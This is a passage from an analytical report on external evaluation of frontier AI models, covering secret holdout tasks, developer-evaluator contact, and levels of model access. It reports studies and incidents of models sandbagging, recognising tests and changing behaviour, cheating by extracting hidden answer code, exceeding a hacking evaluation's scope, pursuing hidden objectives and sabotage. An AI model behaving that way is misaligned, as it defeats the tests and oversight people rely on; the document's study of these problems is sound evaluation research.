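An evaluator can also make its feedback less informative by answering fully only when it has to. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a procedure of this kind for data analysts who want to check many ideas against the same secret data. Their "reusable holdout" works as follows:

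1. The analyst has a practice set to study freely, while a program guards the holdout. The analyst asks the program a question, such as how often a certain prediction rule is right.
2. The program works out the answer on both sets and compares them. It allows a small difference, and varies the allowance randomly so that the analyst cannot deduce the exact holdout answer.
3. If the two answers are close, the program returns the one from the practice set. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
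4. If the answers differ by more than the allowance, the program returns the holdout answer plus some random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

An analyst whose ideas fit both the practice set and the holdout can ask a very large number of questions, because each confirmation reveals so little about the holdout. The budget falls only when an idea fits the practice set but not the holdout.

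Dwork and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 10,000 random attributes and a random label for each example, so no rule could be expected to be right more than 50% of the time. Their simulated analyst picked attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the practice set and the holdout, combined 500 of them into a rule, and checked the rule on the same holdout. With an ordinary holdout, the rule's estimated accuracy was over 63%. With the reusable holdout, the estimate was valid to within the method's allowance of four percentage points. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the analyst using the reusable holdout still found a good rule.

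An AI evaluator could copy the procedure by giving the developer practice tasks and keeping a second set secret. Most of the time, it would tell the developer only that its practice score holds up. But the secret set may need to be very large. For ten questions, a tolerance of ten percentage points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the formula behind the guarantee requires a holdout of about a million tasks. Dwork and colleagues don't intend those settings for direct use, and their experiment used much less noise, but it still used a holdout of 10,000 examples. With 200 tasks, chance alone can move a score by three or four points, so an allowance of four points would use up the budget on false alarms.

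*The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the reusable holdout's budget, the number of bad ideas it can handle, grows only with the square of the holdout's size. For a small AI test, the useful lesson is probably just to avoid reporting a secret score when "no change" will do.

### Repairs need the most revealing feedback

A verdict or a score does little to help a developer repair its model, because neither shows how the model failed. If an agent fails a test of whether it stays within its permissions, for example, engineers need to see the instructions it had, the steps it took and the point at which it went wrong.

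Even without the text of the tasks, a list of which ones the model passed carries up to 139 nats for a test of 200 tasks. The ceiling on the gap is 0.59 after one such list and exceeds 1 after three, at which point the formula no longer limits the gap. The text of the tasks carries far more information. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains that the information can be unlimited when the data fully determine the result, and the bound is then vacuous.

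But the bound overstates the damage from disclosing a few tasks completely. If the evaluator hands over ten of its 200 tasks, and these reveal nothing about the other 190, memorising all ten can raise the model's score by at most five percentage points. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) derives a tighter bound that fits this case better because it counts the information about each item separately. Disclosing everything about a few tasks is therefore safer than disclosing a little about all of them, and the evaluator can also remove those few from the score.

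The evaluator could instead describe the fault without showing any tasks, for example that the agent uses other users' passwords when its own don't work. The developer would then write its own examples and train the model on them. This is training on look-alikes, but it is also the repair that everyone wants. The repair is good only if the agent now respects permissions in general, not just in situations that resemble the examples. A secret set in the original style cannot fully test this, so the evaluator also needs some tasks that test for the same fault in a quite different setting.

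### Retiring, dividing and replacing tasks

The obvious compromise, disclosing the tasks the model failed and then retiring them, inflates later scores if done naively. Suppose a model passes 120 of 200 tasks, or 60%. The evaluator discloses 20 of the failures and drops them from the test. The same model now passes 120 of 180, or 67%. Replacing the 20 retired tasks with new ones hardly helps, because the retired tasks were all hard and the new ones are average. The model will pass about 12 of the new tasks and score 66%.

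The evaluator can avoid this by randomly choosing which tasks it may disclose before it tests anything. This gives it a practice set and a secret set from the same source. With 50 practice tasks and 150 secret ones, it could show the developer every detail of the practice results and give only a verdict on the rest. If the practice score rises after a repair and the secret score doesn't, the developer has probably fitted its model to the practice tasks.

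A split works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. A fault that appears in three tasks out of ten will show up about 15 times in the practice set, giving engineers plenty of examples to work with. If a fault appears in one task out of a hundred, the practice set has a 60% chance of missing it. The evaluator may then find it only in the secret set, where it has promised to disclose nothing. For a serious fault, such as an agent copying itself to another machine, keeping that promise would put protecting the test ahead of addressing the danger it is meant to detect. The evaluator should have a rule that lets it disclose and retire the task, and should report doing so, since later scores will be slightly too favourable.

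Writing new tasks for every round is the cleanest solution, because the developer cannot have learned anything earlier about tasks that did not yet exist. Dwork and colleagues describe collecting a fresh holdout each time as the only approach previously known to be safe for analyses that build on earlier results. Creating new tasks is expensive, however. One commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, based partly on job advertisements offering mathematicians $300 to $1,000 per problem. New tasks may also be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes it less clear whether a model has improved.

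An evaluator that cannot afford new tasks could divide its 200 into ten groups of 20 and use each group once. This prevents feedback to the developer from distorting later scores, but it makes every score much less precise. For a model that passes half the tasks, the typical chance error is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 tasks and 11 points with 20. The 11-point error is almost as large as the maximum gap from reusing all 200 tasks for ten pass/fail verdicts. Reuse is therefore probably better if the developer gets only verdicts, but the case for fresh tasks is much stronger if it gets exact scores or more.

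A sensible evaluator would probably combine these methods. It could share practice results in full while the developer is still fixing the model, give only occasional verdicts from the secret set, and save some unused tasks for the most important decision, such as whether the model is safe enough to release.

### Can the test and the model both stay secret?

All of these methods fail if the evaluator runs the secret tasks on the developer's servers and the developer logs them. Some developers promise certain customers that they won't retain data. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) say it is unclear whether this promise applies to external evaluations, or whether anyone could verify it.

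The creators of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark dealt with this problem by keeping two unpublished sets. They tested o3 on a "semi-private" set, which they accept might leak through developers' servers, but not on the fully private set. This protects the fully private set, but it also means that set isn't used on the models people most want to test.

Evaluators may also want to hide their methods. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars detected the official test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed and other signs, and weakened the emission controls at other times. They think this might not have been possible if Volkswagen had known less about the test procedure. An AI developer would not need such software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.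 The model might also recognise the test by itself.

Developers also have secrets, including the model's weights, design and training methods. Bucknall and colleagues call this a *mutual privacy* problem, because each side wants to withhold something the other needs. The developer needs to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits, but the easiest way to check is to watch what the evaluator does, which exposes the test. The evaluator would benefit from seeing inside the model, but that exposes the developer's most valuable property. Bucknall and colleagues argue that most proposals for safer access protect only the developer's secrets. One, for example, lets evaluators run many kinds of analysis on a private model, but only after the developer has read and approved their code.

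They discuss three possible solutions, including a neutral third party that would hold both the model and the test and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the third party. Another possibility is that cryptography might one day prove that a developer had not logged the evaluator's requests, though in March 2025 the authors knew of no work aimed at this.

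The third possibility is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents the computer's owner cannot read. The developer would load the encrypted model, and the evaluator would load the encrypted tasks. After both had approved the test program, the enclave would release only the results they had agreed on. When Bucknall and colleagues wrote, researchers had demonstrated a version that could run only simple benchmarks and revealed the model's design to the evaluator. Agents are harder to test this way because, as OpenAI points out, their performance depends on their tools, memory and environment. All of these would have to run inside the enclave or communicate with it without leaking the tasks.

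Some secrecy also makes evaluations worse. After METR, then called ARC, examined one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but would rather give evaluators more information and access than show developers the test, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows. This seems right for the tasks themselves but less so for general methods, because an evaluator can ask how to get the best performance out of a model, and even describe the kind of agent it plans to build, without revealing the 200 tasks.

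With a perfect enclave, the evaluator would still have to decide what results to send back. Ten exact scores carry up to 53 nats of information whether the tasks run in the enclave or on the developer's ordinary servers, and a developer that has to repair its model will ask for more than scores.

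## Is total separation self-defeating?

A firewall that closed every channel would keep the evaluator's 200 tasks secret and end the developer's hold over its income. The argument against such a firewall is that the evaluator behind it could no longer find out much worth knowing. It has five premises:

1. Only the developer can provide an unreleased proprietary model, so access is already a form of contact.
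2. Without the developer's technical help, evaluators may fail to draw out what a model can do and wrongly report that it is safe.
3. Evaluators cannot interpret their results without facts that only the developer has, such as how it trained the model.
4. A finding that never reaches the developer repairs nothing.
5. Evaluators who lose touch with current practice lose their expertise.

Each premise supports only the kind of contact it describes. For example, a developer may have to supply the model without having to advise the people who test it.

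### Reaching the model

An evaluator with no contact has to wait until the developer releases the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evaluator then cannot detect a dangerous capability before the public has it. The product's safeguards may also hide what the model can do, and limits on how fast customers can send requests may leave the evaluator with too few results to be statistically meaningful. The evaluator cannot test a model that the developer uses only internally.

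Even access before release can come too late. METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. According to OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanied the model, METR was looking for risks that arise as soon as a company uses a model internally or someone steals its weights. If METR had found a serious risk of this kind, the best time to act would already have passed.

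The premise about access is false for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An evaluator can also retrain these models or remove their safeguards without asking anyone. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports and marks three of them "No company involvement". All three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers of open-weight models. But OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their most capable models private, and evaluators can't download even an open-weight model until its developer publishes it.

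An evaluator can also test anonymously by opening an ordinary customer account. It then receives the same product as everyone else, and the developer cannot prepare a special version for the test. This works only after release, and it is risky when the subject is dangerous. OpenAI bans users who seek help with biological weapons, and in extreme cases may report them to the police. OpenAI switched the bans off when UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, but an anonymous evaluator would not have that protection.

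A law could also compel developers to hand over their models. Developers could then no longer refuse access, so evaluators would have much less reason to stay on good terms with them. But someone at the company would still have to deliver the model and explain how to run it, so evaluation would still require some contact.

### Getting the most out of the model

SecureBio's tests of GPT-5 show what an evaluator can miss without the developer's help. SecureBio tested a version with safeguards and a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had modified not to refuse dangerous requests. The version with safeguards refused every prompt in the tests that required the model to act as an agent or write at length. The helpful-only version substantially outperformed experienced people in the agent tests, though not in all of them. On question-and-answer tests, the version with safeguards rarely or never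 refused, and it scored about as well as the helpful-only version or better. An outsider with an ordinary account might therefore have learned what GPT-5 knew about biology, but almost nothing about its ability to carry out a long biological task.

SecureBio needed a different version of the model rather than advice, and the evidence on advice is more mixed. OpenAI warns that results depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier material to keep the important parts available. In UK AISI's hacking exercises, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest budget.

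An evaluator can buy more tokens without talking to anyone at the developer. It can also read OpenAI's published advice on condensing and download the command-line version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which OpenAI suggests as a common harness. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide for outside evaluators on setting up Codex. A developer could publish such a guide, and then even a totally separate evaluator could use it.

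That leaves the knowledge developers won't publish or haven't written down. UK AISI wants regular discussions with a developer's testers, which could pass some of this on. It also asks for the developer's internal results so that it can calibrate its own. This seems sensible, since an evaluator whose results are far below the developer's on a similar test has probably set something up badly. But nobody seems to have measured how much such conversations add once an evaluator has the right version of the model, a good public guide and a large budget. The premise is therefore strong for helpful-only models but only plausible for advice from developers.

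Relying on the developer's advice also carries a risk, because the evaluator may not notice if the advice is mediocre. As a precaution, the evaluator could run both the developer's recommended setup and its own, and report the higher score.

### Interpreting the result

METR's GPT-5 evaluation is the best evidence that evaluators need facts from the developer. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and 15 minutes, compared with an hour and a half for OpenAI's earlier o3. The 95% confidence interval ran from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. METR also used another AI model to check GPT-5's written reasoning in 789 runs for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test, and found no clear evidence of it. But people who read some of the reasoning found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was in a test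 and changed its approach. In one run it identified the exact METR task.

METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster. It also thought the model unlikely to be able to mislead researchers significantly about its abilities, sabotage AI development, or copy itself and operate beyond human control. These conclusions depend on the scores and the written reasoning meaning what they appear to mean. A developer might, for instance, have trained the model in a way that taught it to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. METR therefore asked OpenAI for background information, and OpenAI summarises its assurances roughly as follows:

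| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told it |
|---|---|
| Training gave GPT-5 no incentive to hide relevant information or make the results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities. It had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide or disguise misaligned reasoning |
| GPT-5 was not likely to be much better than earlier models at sandbagging or sabotaging research | The capabilities METR measured fitted the trend for the amount of computing used in training. OpenAI had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
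| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers had seen | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the main results. It knew of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance |

METR could not have established most of this by sending the model more prompts. If OpenAI had a private tool that doubled the length of task GPT-5 could handle, METR's estimate would have been far too low, and METR could not have discovered the error from its own data. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the questions an "assurance checklist" and says the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. According to OpenAI, METR had much more confidence in these conclusions than in those of its earlier pre-release evaluations.

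But the assurances came from an interested party, and a false one could have raised METR's confidence as much as a true one. Three of the six assurances were only that OpenAI knew of nothing to the contrary. The case shows that evaluators need this kind of information, but not that asking the developer is a reliable way to get it.

A year later, METR depended on OpenAI's information even more. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated how long a task could take a person before the model's success rate fell to 50%. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400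 hours. METR considered none of these numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

METR also used OpenAI's reports of incidents inside the company. It found it reassuring that the model misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI had noticed. METR says that if later models seem better behaved, they may only have learned to evade the monitoring, and that nobody can rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

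Open-weight models have the same problem, because downloading a model does not reveal how its developer trained it. Compulsory disclosure is a better reply. If a law required every developer to publish answers to a checklist like METR's, even a totally separate evaluator could read them, and a penalty for false answers would make them more trustworthy than voluntary assurances. But Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, and that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. A standard checklist also would not cover surprises, so an evaluator that saw something odd in its results would still need someone at the developer to ask.

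This premise therefore holds against all the replies, at least for proprietary models. But it justifies only modest contact, because an evaluator can ask its questions and receive the answers in writing.

### Repairing what evaluators find

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described work with the US and UK government institutes that had led to fixes. In July, CAISI had tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. CAISI found two security weaknesses and at first thought attackers could not exploit them, but then combined them with a way of misleading the agent to produce an attack that worked about half the time. It reported this immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

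UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards involved much more contact. From May to August, UK AISI tested prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI tested them again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI supplied helpful-only models, its internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of the AI models that monitored users' requests. It also built special configurations in response to UK AISI's findings. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change its software, retrain some filters and improve how it enforced its rules.

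Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the filters that guard Claude models. Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of the filters, along with the scores the filters assigned to each request. It fixed individual weaknesses, and it redesigned the safeguards after one attack because a simple fix would not have solved the underlying problem.

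The government bodies confirm the outline but add little detail. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), from NIST, the US agency that houses CAISI, refers readers to the companies for the specific improvements. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that non-public tools and details of the safeguards helped its evaluations. The detailed evidence that contact helps therefore comes from the companies that benefited.

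Supporters of separation can reply that none of this requires a conversation. An evaluator could send a report and take no questions, even under total separation if the developer runs a scheme for reporting weaknesses that anyone may use. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent comes close to supporting this reply. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand how the system worked, but it tested the released product. OpenAI does not mention any long discussion before the repair. For a clear fault that the developer can reproduce, a one-way report is probably enough, and the premise then gives no reason to reject total separation.

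One-way reporting works less well for a safeguard that the developer has to rebuild and retest several times. If UK AISI had waited to attack each new version until it was public, the process would have been slower, and the public would have been using the weaker versions in the meantime. Similarly, Anthropic values public bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a weakness, for the number and variety of reports, but finds specialist teams better at uncovering subtle problems.

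Telling developers about a test also does less harm in this kind of testing. UK AISI was looking for new attacks in each round, so revealing the old ones probably did little to weaken its later tests. Disclosure would do much more harm to an evaluator that reuses the same 200 secret tasks.

Two bodies could also split the work, with one advising on repairs and the other judging the result. OpenAI reports that, in UK AISI's view, the safeguards became substantially stronger during the collaboration. By the end, anyone trying to develop an attack that worked on every kind of request would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them. This assessment may well be right, but UK AISI had spent months helping to strengthen the safeguards. A second evaluator with no part in the repairs could have tested the final version.

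With the jobs divided this way, the judge does not need contact with the developer to help with repairs, but the adviser does. The judge still needs access to the model and the facts about its training. The adviser could pass those facts on, but then the judge would depend on the adviser's account as well as the developer's. The arrangement also requires twice as many experts, in a field that has few.

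Sometimes an evaluator has to report a problem with its own test. In August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another company had in some cases exceeded the permitted scope of a hacking evaluation that had begun nine days earlier in a simulated network. OpenAI wants clearer procedures for notifying companies about such incidents and escalating them. If a model were still doing something it shouldn't and the evaluator needed the developer's help to stop it, a public reporting form would be a poor substitute for direct contact.

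### Keeping up with current practice

The claim that isolated evaluators lose their expertise has the least evidence, but it is plausible because evaluation work changes quickly. OpenAI says that many early evaluations treated models as chatbots, asking a question and judging the answer, whereas current models work through long tasks with tools. An evaluator still using the old method would miss much of what models can do. Anthropic says sustained collaboration gives outside teams deep knowledge of its systems, which helps them find more complex weaknesses.

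But an evaluator could have learned about the move from chatbots to agents by reading published research and using the products. Evaluators have also developed some of the field's leading methods. METR created the measure of task length that it applied to GPT-5, and UK AISI built Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, which METR later adopted. These examples show that knowledge about testing doesn't come only from developers, but they don't prove that an isolated evaluator would keep up, because neither organization was isolated at the time.

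An isolated evaluator would more clearly lack knowledge of how a particular company works, such as how its monitoring fits together or which records it keeps. An evaluator that only tests models from outside may never need this knowledge, but one that wants to examine company practices does, and a few weeks inside the company can be productive. METR reports that one of its staff found several new weaknesses in three weeks of testing Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents.

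Evaluators who work with several developers also learn from each. Charnock and colleagues treat this as a security risk, since an evaluator might inadvertently pass one company's methods to another. Developers therefore have a reason to limit the same contact that builds an evaluator's expertise.

### Does anyone defend total separation?

No one seems to defend total separation outright. Those who come nearest want strict firewalls on some channels and openness on others. Brundage and colleagues are strict about money and job changes, but they also want evaluators to see model internals, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne would hide the tests from developers while giving evaluators more access to the models. In practice, METR's evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen come closest to total separation, but METR works with developers on most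 of its other evaluations.

Hardly anyone supports total separation, and it is self-defeating only for some kinds of work. An evaluator that refuses all contact with a developer cannot judge an unreleased proprietary model, because it can neither run the model nor learn how the developer trained it. Evaluators can still do useful work without any contact if they examine released products or open-weight models.

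Isolated evaluators could also check the work of evaluators with closer ties to developers. If an evaluator that has worked with a developer for months reports that the developer's safeguards are strong, and an anonymous tester gets past them in an afternoon, the first evaluator should explain the discrepancy.

### From some contact to close collaboration

An evaluator may need very little contact with the developer. To test an unreleased model on its 200 tasks, the evaluator in the running example needs a login, a version of the model without safeguards, a promise about the logs, written answers to its questions and an address for its report. The evaluator and developer don't have to meet, and the evaluator never has to show anyone the tasks.

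Developers argue for much more than this. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, describes three uses for external evaluators in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the same safety claims with different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks, for example on classified subjects. The Forum considers reviews of test methods most valuable early, when the developer can still change its plans. It also favours repeated exchanges when evaluators review a developer's whole argument that a model is safe.

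OpenAI, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), says that external evaluators protect it against blind spots and confirming its own beliefs. One of its examples is gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. OpenAI had trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could do. Few outside organizations have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked evaluators to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the experiment in response and published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations. An independent test would probably have been worse than this review, even though anyone could later download the model.

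These examples show that collaboration can improve a developer's safeguards and experiments. They are weaker evidence that it improves an evaluator's judgment of the developer. No one ran a comparison, such as giving one team weekly meetings and another only written documents, then counting the weaknesses each found. Some weaknesses found through close access may also matter less in practice. OpenAI acknowledges that some failures UK AISI found would be much harder for malicious users to discover, because they lack such access. The number of weaknesses found is therefore a poor measure of the danger avoided, though it may still be worth fixing these failures before attackers improve.

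The main objection to close collaboration is that it turns evaluators into contractors. OpenAI's published extracts from its agreements call the evaluator "Supplier" and its findings "Supplier Work Product", and require OpenAI's written approval before publication. OpenAI offers to pay all its external evaluators. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers involve evaluators when, and as deeply as, they expect to be most useful, and should give them only the minimum information necessary. An evaluator that supplies expertise a developer lacks for its internal tests is a contractor, and the Forum doesn't claim otherwise.

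OpenAI replies that payment never depends on the result, that some evaluators decline it, and that several have published their own reports after OpenAI reviewed them. METR takes no payment and says it did not change its conclusions or tone when OpenAI reviewed its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. But METR also points out that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It still supports such arrangements as a way to work out, without the extra friction of formal oversight, how external evaluation should operate.

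OpenAI's control over publication matters more than the word "Supplier." Close contact does have a drawback here, because the more an evaluator learns from a developer under terms like OpenAI's, the more of its report the developer can block. Under the published terms, anything an evaluator discovers by using a non-public model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. METR could freely publish the parts of its report that relied on information that had since become public, but not the rest.

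## How does deeper access change where the firewall should sit?

The depth of an evaluator's access affects where a firewall can sit, as well as what the evaluator may publish. An evaluator that only sends prompts to a model can work from its own office without meeting anyone from the developer. One that studies the model's internal activity or training records has to work with the developer's engineers, perhaps for months, so a firewall between the two organisations would end the evaluation.

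### What each level of access allows

With black-box access, an evaluator learns how the model responds to the prompts the evaluator thought to try, and if the model fails a task, the cause may just be poor elicitation.

Developers can give evaluators much more than this without exposing the model's internals. They can share the model's raw reasoning (the text it writes before it answers) or a helpful-only version, and they can let the evaluator fine-tune the model by training it further on examples the evaluator chooses. They can also reveal the probability the model gave to each possible next word, so that the evaluator needs fewer attempts to get a precise result. Charnock and colleagues classify raw reasoning and helpful-only versions as black-box access, and fine-tuning and probabilities as "grey-box".

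White-box access also lets the evaluator read and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The evaluator doesn't need its own copy of the model for this. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis but cannot copy the weights.

An evaluator can have access to training data, documents and staff without having white-box access. Charnock and colleagues think neither kind of access can replace the other. For example, a hidden phrase that triggers bad behaviour can be very hard to find with prompts alone, even for an evaluator that has the whole training dataset.

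| Access | What the evaluator can establish | Contact it cannot avoid | Secrets at risk | Where a firewall can stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Some things the model can do, and obvious gaps in its safeguards | Someone to provide a login before release | The developer's: behaviour that a rival could copy by sending masses of prompts. The evaluator's: its tasks, if the servers log them | Between the two organisations |
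| Added access: raw reasoning, helpful-only versions, fine-tuning, probabilities | Whether refusals hide a capability, whether the model mentions being in a test, and a better estimate of the most it can do | Staff who prepare special versions and explain how to run them | The developer's: a model that will help with an attack, and clues to its design. The evaluator's: the examples it uploads | Between the organisations, with a named support contact |
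| White-box | Whether the model internally registers something it doesn't say, and how its behaviour changes when the evaluator alters its activations | Engineers who run the developer's systems | The developer's: weights and design. The evaluator's: its methods of analysis | Around a small cleared team, and around the developer's training staff |
| Training data, documents and staff | How the developer trained the model, whether a test leaked into the data, and whether staff follow company policy | Interviews and follow-up questions, often on site | The developer's: training methods, plans and known weaknesses. The evaluator's: what it suspects | Inside both organisations, between people with different jobs |

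### Do evaluators find more with deeper access?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) made the general case for deeper access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) summarises the earlier paper's argument that black-box evaluators can mistake what causes a model's behaviour, largely because they lack information about its design.

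In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams that didn't know the objective to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had neither the model's weights nor its training data, failed.

This is suggestive, but the experiment used one model with one objective, and only one team lacked the weights and data. If access made no difference and one of four equally good teams was bound to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the black-box team. The experiment also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a later post that draws on the experiment, adds that human evaluators vary in skill and can't play the same game again once they know the answer.

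Every team in that game was investigating a model that had something to hide, so the game did not measure how often evaluators would accuse a harmless one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, included harmless models. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and a second team had to identify those two. After 160 hours of work with prompts, transcripts and detectors that read the models' activations, the second team had judged only one model correctly and accused all three harmless ones. It then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and judged two correctly, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from random guessing.

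Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question was enough to bring the underperforming models up to their full ability. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so improvement didn't reliably identify the underperforming ones. But an evaluator that wants to know how dangerous a model could be mainly needs to see its full ability, and doesn't have to establish whether the model was hiding it. The game therefore supports fine-tuning access more clearly than access to activations. However, it involved few models and one team of testers, and models that learn to underperform by themselves may be harder to correct.

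*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent as the evaluator, which can repeat an investigation as often as the researchers like. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference or secret geopolitical loyalties, and taught them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses after each attempt. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time.

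The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52% and 58%. Each used a second AI model to write many varied prompts in an unusual format, for example by starting the tested model's answer for it or having it write the user's next message. White-box tools were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on one of the easier groups of models, but made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from sample conversations.

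This result counts against the claim that deeper access is always better. However, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often ignored or misread good evidence from its tools. A human expert in model internals might have done better. The successful black-box tools also required control over the prompt format, which an ordinary customer may not have.

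Evaluators also need to know which situations to test. For another blind game, Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work, for instance by deleting data. The models generally did this only when Anthropic was using them internally. An outsider could send such a model thousands of ordinary prompts and see nothing wrong. A description of Anthropic's internal work might help an evaluator more than access to the weights.

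### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave well in a test because it can tell tests from real use and adjust its behaviour, an ability called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with Miles Brundage's institute AVERI, argues that this ability makes white-box access necessary for tests of deception and loss of control.

An evaluator that can read a model's reasoning will notice when the model writes that it seems to be in a test, as GPT-5 did with METR, but may not know how much the suspicion changed what the model did. Apollo and OpenAI investigated this by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, which standard black-box access doesn't allow. When they removed the passages about being in a test, the rate of covert action rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

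A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. Another method, which translates activations into text, found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the activity associated with this awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat.

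Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. It wants them to see the model's raw reasoning and activations, to be able to fine-tune it, and to test versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can steer its model, altering the activations to make it less suspicious that it is being tested, Apollo thinks external evaluators should be able to do so too. More generally, it wants them to have the same access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

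Apollo's business is testing models for deception, so it would benefit from this access. Its argument is still good, though it applies mainly to reassuring results. If a model deceives its user even while it suspects a test, the black-box evidence of deception remains valid. Capability tests are also less vulnerable, because a model can only spoil them by deliberately underperforming, and fine-tuning may counter that. The o3 experiment, which produced the clearest numbers, needed control over the model's reasoning but not its activations. Steering changes the model, so the evaluator is no longer testing quite the one that customers will use, and some of the extra misbehaviour might be a side effect.

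Deeper access doesn't always require closer contact. A developer could offer steering as a setting that the evaluator switches on remotely, just as it can offer a helpful-only version of the model. The evaluator would need to talk to engineers mainly to find out what the setting does and whether it works.

### Grading access, assurance and risk

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which combine access to the model with information and time:

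- AL1 provides black-box access, including raw reasoning and helpful-only versions, along with basic information and at least 20 business days. It suits minor updates and low-risk models.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, the responses of safety filters and a detailed description of the developer's own tests. It suits models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors.
- AL3 adds activations, full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data, with more than 20 days to study them. It suits cases where the decision to release a model depends on the result.

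They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. As of January 2026, they knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. Even AL1 is demanding by current standards, since SecureBio got only four business days with OpenAI's Astra.

Brundage and colleagues instead grade evaluations on four levels, according to how much confidence they can justify. The levels require more independence from the developer as access deepens.

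| Assurance level | Time and access | Independence | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly black-box, with some documents and interviews | Standard disclosure of conflicts of interest | Any intentional concealment |
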